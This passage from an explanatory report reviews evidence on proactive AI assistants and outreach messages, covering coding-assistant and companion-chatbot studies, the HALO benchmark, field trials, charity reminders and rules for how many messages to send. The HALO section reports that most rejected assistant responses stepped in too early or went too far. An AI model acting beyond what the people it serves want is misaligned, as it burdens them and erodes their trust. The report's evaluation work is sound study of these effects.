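The suggestions also differed in content. Example code that the developer would have to adapt made up 42 percent of the requested suggestions but only 15 percent of the proactive ones, which were mostly ready-made changes. People may also ask for help mainly with harder problems. The reported p-value of 0.0016 comes from a test designed for matched pairs, but the researchers picked 33 sessions of each kind at random, so the pairs weren't matched.

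The comparison behind the 56-second difference includes only 33 proactive sessions, but developers opened about 109 suggestions. If all 33 sessions replaced requests that developers would otherwise have made, those sessions saved about 31 minutes in total. If developers also spent 45 seconds on each of the other 76 suggestions before giving up on them, they lost about 57 minutes. Nobody measured the time spent on those 76 suggestions, so the feature may have saved or lost time overall.

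### Lita, a companion that starts conversations

Companion chatbots are harder to evaluate than programming assistants because conversation has no test cases to pass. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) describe Lita, a companion they ran for about a month on the Slack workspace of nine colleagues at a Japanese company. The message logs also include an account that Ikeda used for testing.

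About every three minutes, Lita's software drafted a thought for each user. The thoughts came from three sources. A second step checked each draft against a set of rules, with an instruction to stay silent when in doubt.

| Source of the thought | Drafted | Sent | Answered within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent conversation | 22,607 | 172 | 40 |
| Something Lita had stored about the user | 19,734 | 123 | 22 |
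| Lita's own supposed concerns | 13,948 | 146 | 30 |
| Total | 56,289 | 441 | 92 |

Only one draft in 612 led to an answer, mostly because the software wrote so many drafts. Users saw only the 441 that were sent as messages, and never the other 55,848. The rules blocked most of the drafts for repeating a recent theme, yet two participants complained that Lita kept returning to the same topics, and one of them said this made replying feel like a chore.

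In a separate conversation log, which is missing a few messages, users answered 96 of 428 proactive messages (22.4 percent) within an hour. When Lita was replying to a user's message, the user wrote back within an hour 72.6 percent of the time.

The comparison doesn't show that people valued Lita's replies about three times as much as its proactive messages. Someone who has just written to Lita is at the keyboard and in the mood to talk, while a proactive message may arrive during a meeting, so the same sentence would probably get more answers as a reply. People also write back when a reply is unclear or wrong, and they can enjoy a friendly remark without answering it.

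Even equal rates wouldn't have shown that the messages helped. To show that, Ikeda and Ishikawa would have needed a holdout group and a measure such as mood or loneliness. One of the comparisons they would like to make is with a version that only responds, but with nine people, such a trial could detect only a very large effect.

The users' ratings were mixed. Six of the nine named "it starts conversations by itself" among the best things about Lita. But on a scale from 0 to 100, they gave an average of only 24 to both the statement that they would miss talking to Lita and the statement that Lita understood them. Six chose the description "someone I don't really know yet". People can evidently like the idea of an assistant that speaks first without caring much about what it says. The participants may have been kinder because they were the researchers' colleagues, although the questionnaire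 was anonymous.

A bug in Lita showed that such ratings can fail to reveal a broken feature. Lita was supposed to build a picture of each user by merging similar observations, but it compared them by splitting sentences at spaces, which Japanese text doesn't have. As a result, it never merged any observations and discarded 73.6 percent of them, losing the most from the people who talked to it most. Users still gave an average of 50 out of 100 to the statement that Lita understood their interests.

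### How benchmarks score proactive help

Developers can't run a month-long study for every new model, so they also use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test cases. A typical case shows what a user has been doing up to a certain moment, and the assistant has to offer something or stay silent. Three quantities are common in the scoring:

- Precision is another name for positive predictive value, here the share of offers that were wanted.
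- Recall is another name for sensitivity, here the share of moments calling for help at which the assistant offered it.
- The F1 score combines the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares several such benchmarks. One of them, ProactiveBench, uses a model trained on people's decisions to accept or reject offers, and its makers reported an F1 score of 66.47 percent for proactive help. Interpreting that score requires knowing what share of the cases called for help. If half did, a program that always offered help would have a precision of 50 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 score of 67 percent.

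As with sepsis alerts, precision also falls when the need for help is rarer. If an assistant speaks up in 80 percent of the cases that call for help and 20 percent of those that don't, its precision is 80 percent in a benchmark with equal numbers of each, but only about 8 percent in a user's day where 2 of every 100 moments call for help.

Other benchmarks score timing, or how closely the help matches a reference answer. Some use a language model to play the user. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, trained and tested an assistant on 1,000 simulated people, each with a week of activities. Simulated people are inexpensive to use and always available, but they may tolerate things that would annoy a real person. The researchers also showed scenarios to 34 real people, who more often preferred the personalized assistant's responses and reported more satisfaction,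 trust and comfort as it adapted to them. These results are ratings of scenarios in which no real appointments were at stake.

HALO, from October 2026, uses human judges. Its test cases involve 50 invented people, each with email, a calendar, a wallet, databases and files. Events arrive one at a time, and at a chosen point the assistant can look around and then notify the person, prepare something, act or do nothing. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten current models, with one verdict per response. When they rejected a response, they noted whether it came too early or too late and whether it did too much or too little.

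Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, with 72.9 percent of its responses judged acceptable, compared with 30.4 percent for the weakest model. In 61.2 percent of all rejected responses, the assistant stepped in too early or went too far. Responses that came too early were almost three times as common as ones that came too late.

Models also earn credit on HALO for staying silent when nothing needs doing, which strongly affects the ranking. The counts below follow from the published percentages for the first- and third-ranked models.

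| Of 800 responses | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable messages or actions | 401 | 500 |
| Unacceptable messages or actions | 158 | 271 |
| Rightly silent | 182 | 22 |
| Wrongly silent | 59 | 7 |

On HALO, Grok gave acceptable help 99 more times than Gemini but also stepped in badly 113 more times. Gemini ranks higher because HALO gives a good silence as much credit as a good message. A user who hardly minds interruptions might be better off with Grok. But unlike most moments in ordinary life, every HALO scenario contains some need, so staying silent more often, as Gemini does, would probably be more useful outside the benchmark than in it.

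Annotators accepted 59.0 percent of reminders when the assistant had read something in the person's files or databases, compared with 40.8 percent when it hadn't. Those reminders were also less likely to contain too little information to be useful (5.2 percent compared with 15.5 percent). For instance, a file might contain the phone number the user needs to act on a reminder to call someone.

Part of the gap exists because better models look at files more often. When Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same point in the same scenario and adjusted for the model, the gap shrank from 18 points to about 9. They also designed the scenarios to require evidence from files or databases, which favors assistants that look. The result supports giving an assistant access to relevant records, as Georgia State did with its texts about overdue balances, but the benefit may be smaller when the records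 are out of date or irrelevant to the task.

### What a verdict on one suggestion misses

At each HALO test point, the software resets the invented person's world, so the assistant's earlier actions have no effect and an annotator judges the tenth reminder of the day as if it were the first. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out users' responses and the combined effect of repeated messages.

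A made-up example shows how much that can matter. Suppose an assistant sends ten messages a day and 28 percent of them are unacceptable, about the share found among the messages and actions from Gemini 3.8 Flash. A user would get about 78 unacceptable messages in four weeks. If each had a 2 percent chance of making the user switch the feature off, only about a fifth of users would still have it on at the end, and the others would miss all the good messages that came later.

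Repetition can also help. An assistant may learn that a user never wants work messages on Sundays, and the user may learn which messages deserve attention. A user might also come to rely on reminders and stop checking the calendar. Judging a single suggestion, however carefully, does not reveal these effects.

The annotators also had no stake in the outcome. Someone reading about another person's week can't easily tell which reminders would have told that person something new. The annotators could judge whether a warning about a missing document seemed sensible, but a real traveler might have packed the document the night before.

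### Field trials with real outcomes

*State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* describes one of the few trials that followed people for weeks, compared outreach with no outreach and measured people's behavior. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for people who get distracted at their computers. The user types an intention, such as "study", and the assistant asks up to two questions to make it more precise. A language model checks the screen every two seconds. If the user seems distracted, the assistant sends a polite notification, and the user can tell it when it is wrong.

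Over three weeks, 22 people used three programs: this assistant, a simpler one that reminded them of their intention without monitoring what they were doing, and one that only recorded their activity. They were off task for an estimated 10.4 percent of the time with the assistant and 16.6 percent with the simple reminder, a difference of about four minutes per hour. They also rated themselves more absorbed in their work with the assistant (3.74) than with the simple reminder (3.34) or recording alone (2.90).

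This is a much better test of benefit than a reply rate, because the users chose the goal themselves and the comparison with a simple reminder shows how much of the effect comes from being reminded at all. Its weakness is that a language model also estimated the time off task. In a separate test, the assistant's detector judged about 88 percent of screens correctly. Random errors would affect every version alike, but the assistant could also change behavior in ways the measurement misses. For example, someone who picked up a phone to escape the notifications would still be counted as focused. Some participants found the notifications a burden, and more time on task doesn't necessarily mean more finished work.

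*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) measured users' accuracy directly, but in a lab. Thirty-two people answered factual questions while sensors recorded their mouse movements and the electrical activity of their skin. When the system predicted that someone was struggling, a language model offered an explanation. People answered 62 percent of questions correctly with this timing, compared with 41 percent when help came at the wrong moments or at random.

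People also accepted the well-timed help most often, so acceptance and the outcome agreed in this trial. That is reasonable when the help is an explanation that bears directly on the answer. The trial compared good timing with bad timing, so it can't show how people would have done if they had needed to ask for help. Liu and colleagues do cite earlier research in which often fewer than 10 percent of survey respondents used optional explanations, which supports the argument that people miss help when they have to request it.

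Larger trials of AI at work usually don't test whether it helps for the assistant to speak first. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a four-week test in early 2024 with 5,940 customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba. Agents were randomly assigned either to see AI suggestions in an extra message box or to have no AI assistant at all. The random assignment is ideal for studying outreach, but the comparison group is not. *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) describes a semester-long trial in a university course, in which 11 teaching assistants saw AI drafts of feedback for some of the work they had graded. In both trials, a difference between the groups would show the value of having AI suggestions, regardless of who started the exchange.

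*Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) isolates that last point with two nearly identical written scenes. In one, a worker asks ChatGPT for help with ideas for a project meeting, and in the other, ChatGPT pops up and offers the same help. Two more scenes replace ChatGPT with a colleague. This is the right comparison, but people who read a scene can only report how they would feel about the message, because they have no real project that the help could improve or harm.

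The next table sorts the main studies by the closest thing to user benefit that each one measured.

| Study | People | Comparison | Closest measure of benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 65 students, 40 minutes | Chatbot that couldn't see the code | Work done |
| Pu and colleagues | 18 students, 90 minutes | Same assistant, on request only | Work done |
| Liu and colleagues | 32 people in a lab | Same help, badly timed | Work done |
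| Choi and colleagues | 22 people, three weeks | Simple reminder, or recording only | Estimated time on task |
| Kuo and colleagues | 15 developers, five days | None | Perceived productivity |
| Ikeda and Ishikawa | 9 colleagues, one month | None | Ratings |
| Xuan and colleagues | 34 people, imagined scenarios | Other versions of the assistant | Ratings |
| Pei and colleagues | 20 annotators, invented users | Ten models | Acceptance |

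Only one of these eight studies is a field trial with both a comparison group and a measure of behavior, and it had 22 participants. None of the eight followed real users for more than about a month, and none measured money saved, bills paid or health. The evidence on today's personal assistants is therefore much thinner than that on text reminders, although the assistants reach millions of people.

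A lack of users can't explain the gap. Alibaba's trial covered about 2.56 million customer chats in four weeks. Meta or OpenAI could keep a small holdout group and compare its late fees or missed appointments with those of other users, among people who had agreed to share those records. They would need to keep the holdout for longer than Alibaba did. Alibaba gave its assistant to every agent the day after the test ended, so the trial can't show what would have happened in a second month.

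## Counting the costs of messages and deciding how many to send

Few of the studies so far measured the time, interruption and annoyance that a message imposes. Signs of this burden include lost time, errors, muting, unsubscribing, and important messages that people later overlook. A deployer can also ask people how much they would pay to get the messages or to stop them.

### Time, muting and neglect

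The time someone spends reading a message is easy to measure because the software records when the message appeared and when the person dismissed it. Getting back to work afterwards can take longer, and the software has no similar record of it. To measure both, a deployer can randomize whether messages arrive during a task, then compare how long everyone in each condition takes to finish and how many mistakes they make.

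The burden of a message depends on when it arrives. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being*, Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues describe a lab experiment in which people did ordinary work such as editing text. Notifications at random moments left them feeling more frustrated and pressed for time than no notifications did, but notifications between tasks had no such effect.

Muting is easy to count, but it understates annoyance because people rarely change their notification settings, as *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016) notes. After the volunteers in that study went a day without notifications, some silenced WhatsApp groups or everything except their messaging apps, and two planned to keep notifications off around the clock. But in an earlier study of email notifications, every participant turned them back on. A deployer could run a similar test by pausing its messages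 for a random group and asking a week later who wants them back.

A user who mutes an assistant also stops getting its good messages, which Yan, in *Push Notifications*, calls a permanent loss of the channel. Suppose an assistant's messages would save a user 100 minutes over the next year, and each extra message has a 0.1 percent chance of leading the user to mute them all. On average, that risk loses the user another 0.1 minutes per message.

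People can also leave notifications on but stop reading them, as with alert fatigue in hospitals. To measure this, a deployer can send random groups different numbers of routine messages for two months, then send everyone the same important one, such as a warning that a payment card is about to expire. If 60 percent of the low-volume group update their card and 50 percent of the high-volume group do, the extra messages caused 10 in every 100 people not to act on the warning.

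### Charity reminders that raised gifts and unsubscribing

Damgaard and Gravert (2016), in *The hidden costs of nudging*, measured the intended effect of a reminder and one unwanted effect in the same trial. The Danish charity DanChurchAid emailed 17,391 past donors to ask for a gift within ten days. A week later it sent a reminder to a random half of them, except those who had already given or unsubscribed.

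| | One email | Email and reminder |
|---|---|---|
| People | 8,692 | 8,699 |
| Gave | 30 (0.35%) | 46 (0.53%) |
| Unsubscribed | 186 (2.14%) | 318 (3.67%) |

The reminder brought in 16 more gifts and led 132 more people to unsubscribe, or about eight for every additional gift. The evidence for the rise in unsubscribing is much stronger than for the rise in gifts, which could be due to chance (p = 0.066). *The Hidden Costs of Reminders*, Gravert's article in Behavioral Scientist, reports a 66 percent rise in gifts, but these counts imply 53 percent.

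Some of the 132 might have unsubscribed when the next newsletter came anyway. The researchers counted only people who used the links in these emails, and people who got the reminder had two chances to do so.

A second trial suggests that such timing matters. In 2015 the charity told about 43,500 people that it normally wrote once a month. It told a random third of them that it would write only once in the next three months. Within three days, 44 people in that group had unsubscribed, compared with 71 in the control group, and about the same share of each group had given. But when the charity wrote to everyone again four weeks later, another 90 people in the first group and 70 in the control group unsubscribed. That brought the totals to 134 and 141, so the promise may mostly have delayed unsubscribing.

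The unsubscribe rate fell from 2.9 percent in the first trial to 0.4 percent in the second. Damgaard and Gravert suggest that people who disliked the emails had already left. A falling unsubscribe rate is therefore weak evidence that people like the messages more.

The researchers estimate from the second trial that each email cost its recipient 12.95 Danish kroner ($2.35) in annoyance, about three minutes' pay at the average Danish wage. They inferred this from the 0.5 percent of the control group who unsubscribed, using a model in which people weigh a year of emails against the satisfaction of making gifts they would otherwise forget. The model assumes that the emails annoy everyone equally, but the people who unsubscribed probably minded them more than most, so the average cost may be much lower.

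On these estimates, the charity gained about 1 krone per recipient, after allowing for lost future gifts, while recipients lost 1.69 kroner on average. The recipients' loss is sensitive to how many people give. The researchers assumed 1.53 percent, and recipients would have broken even at about 1.8 percent. In the control group, 0.65 percent gave after that email, and at that rate the average loss would be about 8 kroner.

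### What households would pay for energy reports

In *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Allcott and Kessler (2019) used willingness to pay to evaluate home energy reports, letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbors' and suggest ways to save. About 10,000 households in New York State received up to four reports over a winter.

The last report came with a survey that offered choices such as four more reports plus a $9 check, or a $10 check alone. A household that chose the reports valued them at $1 or more. Other choices let households give up money to stop the reports. The utility company then sent checks and reports according to the answers.

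According to J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, households would pay an average of $2.80 for another winter of reports, and one in five would pay at least $9. But 34 percent would turn the reports down even if they were free, or would pay to avoid them, so a large minority would be better off without them despite the positive average.

Evaluations of such programs usually compare the value of the energy saved with the cost of running the program. According to J-PAL, households also gave up about $2.10 each in money, time, comfort and peace of mind to save that energy. Counting this loss reduced the estimated gain to society from about $2.87 per household to $0.77.

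The wording of a message can make people value it less. When the survey reminded a random group that the reports compared them with their neighbors, the average amount they would pay for the reports fell by $0.69. An assistant that tells users they spend more on takeout than people like them could easily have the same effect.

In a 2016 working-paper version of *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, Allcott and Kessler conclude that sending the reports only to people who sign up would do little good, because too few of those who would benefit would sign up. Sending them to the households that a model predicts will gain most would work better, and in the 2019 version they estimate that this would double the total gain.

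### Notifications in batches, and none at all

People get more than 60 phone notifications a day on average, according to research that Fitz and colleagues cite, so an assistant's messages usually arrive among many others. The researchers tested whether delivering all of a phone's notifications in batches would help. For two weeks, an app controlled when 237 people in India got notifications, randomly assigning them to get them as usual, every hour, three times a day or not at all.

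The table shows average daily ratings from 1 to 7. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the usual delivery.

| | As usual | Hourly | Three times a day | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt stressed | 2.81 | 2.64 | 2.42* | 2.94 |
| Felt productive | 4.37 | 4.71 | 4.94* | 4.50 |
| Felt anxious | 2.68 | 2.75 | 2.89 | 3.17* |
| Felt they were missing important notifications | 2.74 | 3.23 | 3.62* | 3.47* |

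Getting notifications in three batches a day left people feeling less stressed and more productive, though more worried about what they were missing. (The paper's abstract also lists "lower productivity" for this group, apparently by mistake.) Hourly batches made little difference. People who got no notifications had none of the benefits and were more anxious.

These results are promising but uncertain. The researchers compared nearly 30 measures without correcting for multiple comparisons, and they left out 108 people who hadn't completed enough surveys. Most of the notifications presumably came from friends, colleagues and other apps. People have good reason to be anxious about missing those, but perhaps not about missing an assistant's suggestions.

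When the researchers later asked about their time in the study, participants didn't report noticing the effects, and they greatly underestimated how many notifications they had received. A deployer that asks users whether its messages are stressful could therefore miss harm that it would find by comparing randomly assigned groups.

Batching suits messages that can wait. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (1999) describes the choice as balancing the harm of interrupting someone against the harm of delay. A weekly digest is almost as useful at three in the afternoon as at noon, but news of a canceled flight could become useless in those three hours.

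### What Facebook's long experiment shows about engagement

Sending fewer messages can also be good for the company. In Facebook's long experiment with fewer notifications, use first fell and later rose above the usual level. Facebook had kept only the relevant notifications, according to Sigerson and colleagues. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar result at YouTube, which ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was above that of a holdout group.

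The Facebook result is some of the best evidence for the view that engagement and user benefit agree in the long run. Most users would presumably rather have fewer irrelevant interruptions, and over a year the company gained from this too. A two-week test would have led Facebook to bring the notifications back. On this view, the problem is that tests are too short, and a patient company that cares only about use will still end up treating its users well.

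However, the experiment measured time spent on Facebook, so it shows that the change increased use but not whether it helped users. People may have come back because the remaining notifications were worth opening, or because they had formed a habit of checking Facebook in case they had missed something. The trial by Fitz and colleagues is some evidence against the second explanation, since people who received notifications in three batches a day worried more about missing them but unlocked their phones about a third less often. Even so, one experiment can't show that use and benefit to users usually go together.

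Defenders of engagement can also point out that benefit is hard to measure directly. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to what a platform shows seldom affect satisfaction or well-being enough for a typical experiment to detect. This is a problem for a social network, which affects people's lives in many small ways, but much less of one for an assistant that reminds people to pay bills, because late fees are easy to count.

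### When to send a message

Horvitz's proposal to weigh expected benefits against expected costs leads to a simple rule. Send a message when

chance that it changes things for the better × gain if it does > attention cost.

The table applies the rule to three invented messages, each with an attention cost of 0.25 minutes.

| Message | Chance it helps | Gain if it does | Expected gain | Gain minus cost | Send? |
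|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight change | 0.6 | 10 minutes | 6 minutes | +5.75 | Yes |
| Weekly digest | 0.1 | 3 minutes | 0.3 minutes | +0.05 | Barely |
| Check-in | 0.02 | 5 minutes | 0.1 minutes | −0.15 | No |

The flight change message would pass even if it took three minutes of the user's time, as in the charity estimate. The digest would fail if the deployer added just 0.1 minutes for the risk that the user mutes everything. A deployer should therefore focus on measuring the messages that narrowly pass or fail.

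Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* reports that Meta predicts the chance that someone clicks on a message. The chance that the message helps is different, because it has to include people who benefit without clicking and leave out people who would have managed without the message, as with displaced sessions. If 40 percent of travelers would have heard from the airline in time anyway, the flight alert can help at most 60 percent.

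The deployer doesn't have to estimate the chance and the gain separately. If a randomized trial finds that 20 digests save each user 6 minutes in total, the expected gain is 0.3 minutes per digest. That figure should also include any harm, such as time people lose to mistaken alerts.

A message that takes more time than it saves on average may still be worth sending to some users. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the check-in will help any given user in one fifth of the user base, and no chance that it will help the rest, for an average of 2 percent. The expected gain for each user in the first group is 0.5 minutes, twice the time the message takes up. If the deployer can identify these users, it should send the check-in only to them.

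### How many messages to send

The rule applies to each message separately, but the fifth message of a day is usually more annoying than the first. It can also make people less likely to read the other four. In the next example, an assistant has seven possible messages and sends the most useful ones first. The cost is either 0.25 minutes for every message, or 0.25 minutes for the first, 0.5 for the second, 0.75 for the third and so on.

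| Messages sent | Expected gain from the last one | Total net gain, constant cost | Total net gain, rising cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.75 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 7.50 | 7.25 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 8.25 | **7.50** |
| 4 | 0.6 | 8.60 | 7.10 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 8.75 | 6.25 |
| 6 | 0.3 | **8.80** | 5.05 |
| 7 | 0.2 | 8.75 | 3.50 |

With a constant cost, the assistant should send six messages. With a rising cost, it should send three, because the fourth gains the user 0.6 minutes but costs 1 minute. A deployer that wrongly assumed a constant cost of 0.25 minutes per message would send all six, since each passes the simple rule at that cost. The user's net gain would then be 5.05 minutes, less than from the first message alone.

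Only a trial that randomizes the number of messages can show how fast the harm grows as messages increase, and the answer will differ between people. Behavioral Scientist reports that most donors to the Danish charity gave once or twice a year, so even a monthly email was too much for some. The language app Duolingo adjusts to each person by stopping its daily reminders after five days without a lesson. Repetition can also matter. Instagram's ranking system can now lower the score of notifications that are too similar in content, author or type, and Meta can adjust the size of each penalty.

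### What an evaluation report should contain

An evaluation of outreach should let readers compare the messages' benefits to users with their burdens. This invented report covers bill reminders from a bank's assistant.

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Messages per person | Average 6, median 5; one person in 20 got 15 or more |
| Holdout group | 20,000 of 40,000 users, drawn at random before the first reminder |
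| Outcome and date | Share of users charged a late fee from January 1 to March 31 |
| Effect with its interval | 8.0%, compared with 9.0% in the holdout: 1.0 point lower (95% interval 0.5 to 1.5) |
| Costs | 10 seconds of attention per message; 3.0% muted the app, compared with 2.4% in the holdout |
| Heavy users | 0.2 points lower (−1.0 to 1.4) among the tenth who used the app most before the trial |
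| Vulnerable users | 3.0 points lower (−0.3 to 6.3) among 2,000 users who had told the bank they were in debt |
| Stopping rule | End the trial on February 15 if muting is more than 2 points higher than in the holdout |

The bank could truthfully advertise that its reminders cut the share of users with late fees by 11 percent. The full report shows that for every 1,000 users, the reminders spared about 10 people a fee, took up 1,000 minutes and led 6 more people to mute the app. That is 100 minutes of users' attention for each person spared a fee. If each person spared saved $30, the reminders were worthwhile only if users value their attention at less than $18 an hour. This calculation leaves out the muting.

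The bank should report how messages are spread across people as well as the average per person, because annoyance probably falls mostly on those who get the most. It should define heavy users by their activity before the trial, since the reminders can change how much people use the app. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short experiments tend to include too many very active users and can miss inactive ones altogether. Their results may therefore not apply to less active users.

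Deployers need to measure results for vulnerable users separately, because these users may look unusually satisfied. In *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019), people who felt that their Facebook use was harming their lives were slightly more likely than others to respond to notifications about replies to their comments. This is a correlation, so the notifications may not have caused the problem. But a deployer that judged its messages by response rates would conclude that they helped these people slightly more than others.

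The bank has to set the stopping rule before it sees any results. If it checks five times during a trial and stops at the first significant result, a useless program has about a 14 percent chance of seeming to work, instead of 5 percent. A fixed rule for stopping if the program does harm also helps, because a team that has spent months on a feature will be tempted to wait for better numbers.

Even a small deployer can count messages and mutes and draw a random holdout with almost no effort. Writing down the outcome, the date and the stopping rule takes perhaps an hour. Researchers can do this in a public registry. Damgaard and Gravert (2015) registered the second trial in *The Hidden Cost of Nudging* a day before its listed start.

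A small deployer's trial cannot estimate effects precisely or give separate results for small groups. With 500 users split evenly, the interval around the effect on late fees would extend about 5 percentage points either way, so the trial could detect only a very large benefit or harm. The deployer should still publish the interval, because other small deployers may be able to combine their results with it.

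The deployer can also use the sending rule to find kinds of message that are clearly not worth sending. If each message takes 0.25 minutes of the recipient's time and a helpful one saves 5 minutes, at least one message in 20 has to help. The deployer could pick 100 recent messages of one kind at random and ask the recipients whether each one told them something new that they then acted on. People who answer such questions probably like the assistant more than most users do, so the count is likely to be too high. If it is still below five, the deployer has good reason to stop sending that kind of message.
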